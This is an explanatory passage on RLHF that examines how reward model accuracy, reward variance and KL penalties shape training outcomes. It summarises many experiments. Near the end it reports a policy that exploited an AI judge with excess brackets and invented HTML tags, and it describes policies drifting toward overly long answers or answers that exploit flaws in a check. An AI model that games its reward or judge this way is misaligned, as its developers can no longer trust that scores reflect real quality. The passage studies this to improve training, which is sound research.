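The three runs with flipped labels follow a pattern that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive for a simpler kind of reward. They consider tasks where each answer is right or wrong and a noisy check either passes or fails it. The policy trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes a wrong answer, and let $J$ be the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. In their model, $p$ changes at the rate

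$$\dot p = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $J$ can change sign. If it is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Tests on Python programming tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same switch at $J = 0$.

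This condition is the same as a pairwise accuracy of 50%, because the check ranks a right answer above a wrong one with probability $(1+J)/2$ if ties are broken by a coin flip. A check that passes 60% of right programs and 50% of wrong ones has a pairwise accuracy of 55%. In this model, the noise only slows training, which still eventually eliminates wrong answers.

The result depends on errors being random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. But reward models usually make systematic errors. They give a particular kind of bad answer a high score every time, and the policy learns to write it. The 1% defect in the previous section was a systematic error.

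Even random mistakes in the labels may do more damage than an accuracy test shows. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that randomly flipping up to about 30% of the labels barely lowered reward models' accuracy, although it made their predictions less confident. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports a PPO experiment in which the policy's win rate was 74.3% when the reward model had clean labels and 48.7% when 30% of the labels were flipped. The policy trained with the noisy reward model also moved further from the starting model. Together, these results make it plausible that the same reward model can pass an accuracy test and fail in PPO, but they don't prove it, because the two experiments used different setups.

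### How the choice of test pairs changes the answer

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link between accuracy and results more systematically. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each one served in turn as the gold reward model, and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured how much of the possible gain each proxy delivered:

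$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is a policy trained directly on the gold reward. A value of 1 means the proxy did as well as the gold reward model, and a negative value means the policy scored below the starting model.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce very different shares of the gain. The PPO figure is uncertain because it was 0.48 in a second series with the same reward models, also without a KL penalty.

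Wen and colleagues also analysed a version of the previous section's Gaussian case, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. At pairwise accuracy $a$, the share of the increase in proxy reward that is real is $\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$, or about 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 35% at 70% and 65% at 80%. The measured results included clear exceptions. With one gold reward model, true reward barely fell as best-of-N selection grew stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

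The choice of test pairs changed how well accuracy predicted the outcome, though not always as one might expect:

- Testing on answers from the starting model raised the correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64.
- The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the most informative pairs set a very good answer against a middling one, which fits the earlier point that mistakes near the top of the ranking do the most damage.
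- Matching the subject of the test to the subject of the training prompts helped for best-of-N but not for PPO. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO results on maths prompts, while accuracy on safety pairs had a correlation of 0.31 with them.
- Five answers per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67.

Raising the KL penalty from 0 to 0.05 increased the PPO correlation from 0.48 to 0.67, but also made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best policy.

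### Harm at 66% accuracy and success at 54%

A more recent experiment contradicts the rule that harm starts when a reward model's accuracy falls to chance. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which of two answers meets a particular user's stated needs when both are of good general quality. The researchers then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters against six reward models, and a larger model judged the results. The starting model scored 0.136.

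| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

With PPO, two reward models that ranked about two-thirds of pairs correctly left the policy scoring well below the starting model. The least accurate of the six, barely better than guessing, more than doubled the policy's score. Best-of-16 improved on the starting model with all six reward models, so the harm appeared only with PPO.

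The data from Ma and colleagues don't justify their claim that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. The rank correlation is 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, and with only six reward models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Removing InternLM2 1.8B raises the PPO correlation to 0.90. The training also looks unstable, since the policy trained with Skywork V2 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society. A tiny policy with no KL penalty is easy to break, and a more cautious run might have avoided the losses. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can do harm even when its accuracy on relevant questions is well above chance.

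### Why there is no universal threshold

Other recent experiments found a weak link between accuracy and results. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and performance after RLHF for reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. Most of those reward models scored between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to separate them. A stricter score that included the quality of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better chat performance. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to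 make answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

No threshold can be universal, partly because a reward model's accuracy differs from test to test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used the same starting model as Malik and colleagues and another set of 17 reward models. Accuracy on the paper's own test of cultural awareness explained more than 60% of the variation in results after training, while accuracy on an established multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. Different reward models would pass a 70% cut-off depending on which test a developer used.

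Even on a fixed test, accuracy doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones. Whether training does harm also depends on the policy, as the Llama-based reward models show, and on how hard the developer trains it. Chance is a useful lower limit, because a reward model that ranks answers in the wrong order more often than not on relevant prompts will almost certainly do damage. No accuracy short of perfection guarantees that training will help, and training with even a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a simpler method.

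A threshold can still be useful within one setup. With a Tulu policy, a Tulu-based reward model and matching data, a score of 50% on RewardBench 2 was enough to match DPO, and higher scores didn't improve the result further. Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to apply the training recipe of the top reward model on a leaderboard to their own model, rather than download that reward model.

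## Why can a more accurate reward model produce a weaker model?

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the answers a policy usually writes all get nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy, even if the ranking is correct. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps between those scores can produce a better policy in the same amount of training.

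Slow improvement of this kind can leave a policy worse than one trained with DPO, which is the second harm, but it doesn't make the policy worse than the starting model. That happens only if the reward model favours bad answers, which high measured accuracy doesn't rule out either.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose a policy generates each of four answers a quarter of the time. A narrow reward model scores neighbouring answers 0.01 apart, and a wide one scores them 1 apart. Both models rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same accuracy.

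Policy gradient training changes each answer's logit, the raw number from which the policy computes a probability. In the simplest policy, where every answer has its own logit, the logit of answer $y$ changes in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's average score on that prompt.

| Answer | Narrow score | Wide score | Change in logit, narrow | Change in logit, wide |
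|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.03 | 3 | +0.00375 | +0.375 |
| Good | 0.02 | 2 | +0.00125 | +0.125 |
| Fair | 0.01 | 1 | −0.00125 | −0.125 |
| Poor | 0.00 | 0 | −0.00375 | −0.375 |

After one step with a learning rate of 1, training with the wide reward model raises the best answer's probability from 25% to 35%, while training with the narrow one raises it to 25.1%. With the narrow reward model, it takes roughly a hundred steps to reach 35%.

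Reward variance measures this difference. It is the average squared distance between $V$ and the scores of the answers that the policy writes. Here it is 1.25 for the wide reward model and 0.000125 for the narrow one.

A KL penalty can make the difference permanent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives the best answer a probability of almost 100% under the wide reward model, but only 29% under the narrow one.

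### What rescaling can fix

Multiplying the narrow scores by 100 makes the two reward models identical, so comparing their reward variances means little until both use the same scale. Developers often normalise scores for this reason.

A single scaling factor for all prompts can't fix a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and barely at all on others. The original form of GRPO instead divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, so the two reward models above would produce the same update. But this also magnifies tiny gaps that are only noise.

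### How low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time that policy gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount:

$$t \;\geq\; C \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The average is over the training prompts and the starting model's answers, and $C$ depends on things like the size of the improvement and the KL penalty. The limit applies to both true reward and proxy reward. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. For the simple policy in the example, the paper's proof gives a stronger limit with an exponent of −1/2, which matches the hundredfold slowdown.

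Low reward variance makes the initial gradient small, and the main step in the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly, so training stays slow. The theorem doesn't establish that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025) proves a result in that direction, that a prompt's expected improvement is at least proportional to its reward variance, but this covers only improvement in the score used for training.

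A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long to improve a policy, since its scores can be arbitrarily close together. An almost completely inaccurate one can improve it quickly. For example, a reward model might give one excellent answer a score of 1 and rank all the others backwards, with scores near 0. If there are 1,000 possible answers, it orders only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy soon learns to write the excellent answer, provided it sometimes wrote that answer before training. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models aren't inherently bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve a policy quickly and others slowly.

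### When a proxy beat the true reward

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they first fine-tuned on example answers. They used scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They then trained five proxy reward models on preference data, varying the share of prompts with answers from the starting model from 0% to 100%. The remaining prompts had answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. They trained the language model with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO.

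| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% starting-model answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

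Training on the shrunken reward raised true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Early in training, a proxy could even raise true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This lead lasted about two epochs, which in this software amounted to one pass over the prompts. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

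The way the researchers normalised the scores helps explain the result. They divided each reward model's scores by the standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, which sets the total variance to 1, so each variance in the table is roughly the share of the variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in ArmoRM's scores was between prompts, and this part can't help a policy choose between two answers to the same prompt. A smaller share of the proxies' variation was between prompts.

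After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was negative, at −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the starting model's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. But these figures come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to improve the language model slowly. In four repeats with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. The combined measure reached 0.73 or more in three of the repeats and 0.29 in the fourth. There is good evidence that variance matters, but only weak evidence that it predicts results better than accuracy does among ordinary reward models.

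### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Two reward models might each give a high score to a different excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes one of those answers but almost never the other will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first and hardly at all from the other. Razin and colleagues prove that in such a case neither reward model is better for every policy. This may be why the top-scoring reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment improved a Tulu policy so little.

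They also trained several policies with about 1 to 3 billion parameters against four public reward models with up to 8 billion. The table shows the gain in normalised true reward, with each reward model's score on the original RewardBench in brackets.

| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | Tulu V2 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
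| Pythia 2.8B | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The best reward model depended on the policy being trained, although some of the differences between reward models were small. It also depended on the algorithm. When GRPO replaced RLOO, the Tulu reward model was no longer the best for the fine-tuned Llama 1B.

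RM-Gemma 2B shows why high reward variance isn't enough. Its variance was the highest for every policy, and it always produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate reward model. With Pythia 2.8B as the policy, proxy reward rose by 0.58 and true reward by only 0.09.

### Variance between equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) that the source of the variance in rewards matters more than the amount. The policy benefits when better answers score higher than worse ones, but it learns something irrelevant when equally good answers get different scores.

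One of their prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct, since Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah won the men's doubles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8, slightly above Farah. The 18-point gap between the two correct answers adds a lot of reward variance, but it mainly rewards naming a singles champion. ArmoRM, which served as the ground truth in the experiments above, also scored Sock above Farah.

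Most accuracy tests miss this problem because they count one answer in each pair as better. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure how often a reward model scores a better answer above a worse one separately from how often it treats equally good answers as tied. To create ties, they estimate the uncertainty in each score by randomly switching off parts of the reward model, then group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. On tests of mathematics and instruction following, policies trained on the grouped scores were never significantly worse than those trained on the raw scores, and often much better.

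*ReDit* (2025) reports success with what looks like the opposite treatment, adding random noise to rewards that take only a few values. Both treatments could work, because fresh noise averages out over many updates, whereas the policy can learn a reward model's consistent bias toward singles champions.

### How a mediocre answer traps training

High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training either. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer even when the reward model is perfect.

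In one of their simulations, the policy starts with a 5% chance of writing the best answer, which has a reward of 1, and a 50% chance of writing a mediocre answer with a reward of 0.8. The other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0, so by the formula above the best answer's logit rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre answer's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The mediocre answer's logit rises so much faster that the best answer's probability falls at first. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the reward variance is only 0.0004 and training almost stops.

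Now suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre answer at −1. The average score becomes −0.9. The best answer's logit now rises at a rate of 0.095 and the mediocre answer's falls, so the policy moves directly toward the best answer. The mistake helps even though it cuts the initial variance of the scores from 0.82 to 0.19.

Shang and colleagues call this kind of mistake beneficial. They call the errors about rare or low-scoring answers, described in an earlier section, benign. An error is harmful if a bad answer gets the highest score, or if it gets a middling score and is common enough that the policy gets stuck producing it.

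The theorem guarantees that the delay caused by the trap grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer, but the relative effect it guarantees is modest. The best answer has to become 8,192 times rarer to double the ratio between the theorem's bounds on training time with and without the trap. The theorem also assumes that learning one answer doesn't affect the others. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it can help the model learn the best one.

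Partial credit can keep a real language model from learning the whole task. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two formatting constraints, such as starting with a verb, in the same response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for satisfying either one could leave the model satisfying only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach both, but when such responses were rare at the start, the model learned neither constraint in about half of the runs.

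### Counting only the mistakes that matter

This classification suggests a better accuracy test. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy counts a misranked pair as an error only if the worse answer scores at least as high as the average score of the policy's answers, estimated from ten samples. If the average is 2 and the reward model gives the better answer 0.5 and the worse one 1, the pair does not count as an error, because training will usually make both answers less likely.

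They tried the measure in the experiment with 13 reward models mentioned in the previous section. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the gain in true reward, calculated from their published results.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 |
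| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted results better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies and about equally well for the others. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of these correlations does. For Qwen the two measures are nearly identical, probably because the untuned model's answers score so low that harm-aware accuracy discounts few mistakes. Weighting each pair of answers by how likely the policy was to write them didn't consistently help. Both kinds of accuracy predicted results much less well when measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

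### Actual decline at 83% accuracy

One of the 13 reward models, InternLM2 1.8B, made Llama 1B and Qwen worse rather than just slowing their training. It ranked 82.8% of pairs from the training prompts correctly, the sixth-best result, but it reduced Llama 1B's true reward by 1.9, while the other 12 reward models all raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. A GPT model that compared answers from before and after training preferred the trained Llama's answers only 0.9% of the time. The trained Qwen won 19% of its comparisons, against at least 92% with every other reward model.

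This is the first harm in an extreme form, and neither accuracy measure predicted it. InternLM2's harm-aware accuracy for Llama 1B was 85.0%, the same as that of a Skywork reward model that improved the policy by 0.39. InternLM2 also gave OLMo its largest gain, and it improved Llama 3B, though less than any other reward model did. In the Personalized RewardBench experiment, it more than doubled a small Qwen policy's score.

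Low variance can't explain a collapse like this, because it would have left the policy near where it started. The accuracy test used existing UltraFeedback answers, so it could easily have missed errors on the answers the policies learned to write.

### The Accuracy Paradox study

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea that too much reward model accuracy can hurt. Its experiments used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Training them for different numbers of steps gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

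The judges were other reward models, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%. They were hardly better than the best reward models in the experiment, so they could have missed real improvements. The paper lists a single random seed and selects the best result from many combinations of reward model and training length. If ten reward models were equally good for training, one of the nine less accurate ones would produce the best result 90% of the time by chance alone.

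Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they don't test this directly. Reward variance offers only a partial explanation. The reward model that produced the best language model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality. Chen and colleagues also measured this variation over the course of training, which isn't the same as variance between answers to one prompt.

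The study supports the claim that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy, and later experiments with larger models confirm this. The study doesn't establish that moderate accuracy is best. Chen and colleagues note that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model design.

### When accuracy matters most

Best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking of answers, so it would always pick the same answer with either the narrow or the wide reward model in the first example. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, whatever its variance.

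Accuracy also matters more as training gets longer. A short run may end before a slow but accurate reward model has had much effect, and before a fast but inaccurate one has done any damage. In the Pythia experiments, models trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting model. If the reward model ranks answers to the training prompts perfectly, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective has at least as high a true reward on those prompts as the starting model. This is because it never raises a worse answer's probability by a larger factor than a better one's.

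## What happens when the model's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on?

The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes. After thousands of updates, the policy's answers may be longer, more confident or more heavily formatted than any that people ranked. The reward model's scores are then extrapolations, based on patterns that fitted the old answers. Each update also makes overrated answers more probable, so training tends to move the policy toward the reward model's mistakes.

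Suppose answers get better as they lengthen to 300 words and worse beyond that, and the starting model writes between 50 and 200 words. In every ranked pair of its answers, the longer one is better, so a reward model that scores answers only by word count has an accuracy of 100%. Training against it improves the policy while answers grow toward 300 words, then makes it worse. Once all the answers are longer than 300 words, the reward model ranks every pair in the wrong order. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length to illustrate this failure, and reports seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

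Ranking more of the starting model's answers wouldn't help here. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this into a general argument. Let $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)$ be the reward model's average loss on pairs of answers that policy $\pi$ writes. Unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers lead to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that fit those answers best. The current policy's answers have their own best-fitting parameters, $\theta^*$, and by definition

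$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are guaranteed to be equal only at the start of training, before the policy has changed. After that, even unlimited data and training may not lead to the best policy. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. A more flexible reward model that could do so could fit both old and new answers, but it would still need data on both, and in the example nobody ranked a 400-word answer.

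### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as it is optimised further against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

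Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gold reward, counted from the starting model's average, followed two laws:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Early gains are fast when $\alpha$ is high, and they erode quickly when $\beta$ is high.

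For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. It falls back to the starting model's level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. The divergence doesn't need to be measured, because a standard formula gives it as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats.

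| Samples (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The same calculation for reinforcement learning puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the return to the starting level at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the law holds that far out, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one ends up no better than the starting model, and a longer run ends up worse. In the example, best-of-N peaks at 147 samples per reply and returns to the starting level at 24 million. A developer is unlikely to draw that many samples by accident, but could train three times too long without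 noticing.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

They attribute $\beta$ mainly to response shift, since independent Gaussian errors alone would let true reward keep rising. This is an interpretation, and it needs qualifying for best-of-N, which only returns answers that the starting model wrote. The shift in that case is toward answers the starting model seldom writes, like the 1% of defective answers in an earlier section. Reinforcement learning can go further and make an answer common even if it would never have appeared in any sample from the starting model.

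Larger proxy reward models had a lower $\beta$, so true reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons gave a clear improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

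KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, but reached a higher peak of true reward. DPO policies over-optimise as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and its relatives, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the fit is little evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

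These experiments define true reward as the gold model's score, so they leave out the errors people make when labelling answers. Over-optimisation also occurs with human labels. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each half. The language model was then trained against one of them, and after about 150,000 training samples, its gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Both reward models had learned from the same kinds of old answers and could make the same mistakes on new ones, so true reward may have stopped rising earlier.

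### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the attainable gain in true reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The derivation treats the true reward of each possible answer as an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes that a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, which gains at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The KL budget $K$ separately limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$,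 even for a policy trained on perfect information. The paper also constructs datasets and reward models that come within a constant factor of the lower of the two limits.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and so very slowly. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, which justifies about twice the KL budget. Over the same range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55.

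Exceeding the budget does no harm in this idealised model. The constructed reward model scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, so an answer unlike anything in the comparisons gets an average score, and training doesn't push the policy towards it. An ordinary reward model may give such an answer the highest score, and true reward then falls at the point where the theory predicts it will level off.

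To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each proxy. One set of tests used best-of-N, and the other reweighted the sampled answers by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, which imitates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. The table shows how much of the variation in peak reward each of four formulas explained in the reweighting tests, where 1 is a perfect fit.

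| Proxy | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Returns clearly diminish much faster than $\sqrt{M}$ would imply. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. The two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better only for the larger proxies with exact labels. All the fits were looser with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones. Each fit also includes a free constant, as in $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, so the 40% rise in $\sqrt{\log M}$ doesn't mean a 40% rise in true reward.

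The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit of more data probably came from seeing more kinds of prompts. The researchers used the gold model, which a developer doesn't have, to pick the best amount of optimisation for each proxy. They used no human labels. They also trained no policies, so the tests leave out the more extreme drift that reinforcement learning can cause.

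### What a KL penalty prevents

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, as ending the run sooner would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert, in a textbook, writes instead that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence.

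Stopping training early can still determine whether the model ends up better or much worse. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with and without the penalty. For chat, a reward model supplied the reward, and the table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. For maths, the reward came from either an exact check or a small language model acting as judge, and the table shows the share of problems solved.

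| Task and reward | Policy | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
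| Maths, exact check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, exact check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The fall from 37.5% to 1.9% is the clearest example of the first harm. The judge was given the correct answer, but the policy trained without a KL penalty still learned to exploit it, with tricks such as excess brackets and invented HTML tags. With the penalty, the same policy improved to 55.5%. An exact check left far less to exploit, and there the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points. Several recent projects that train on rule-based rewards, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty.

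A KL penalty also preserves the starting model's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment with automatically checked answers in which raising the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training without the penalty had made answers that exploit flaws in the check rarer than in the starting model, and the penalty made them more common again.

The KL penalty can also fail in theory because, as an earlier section explained, no penalty is strong enough if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward solves this problem, and conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

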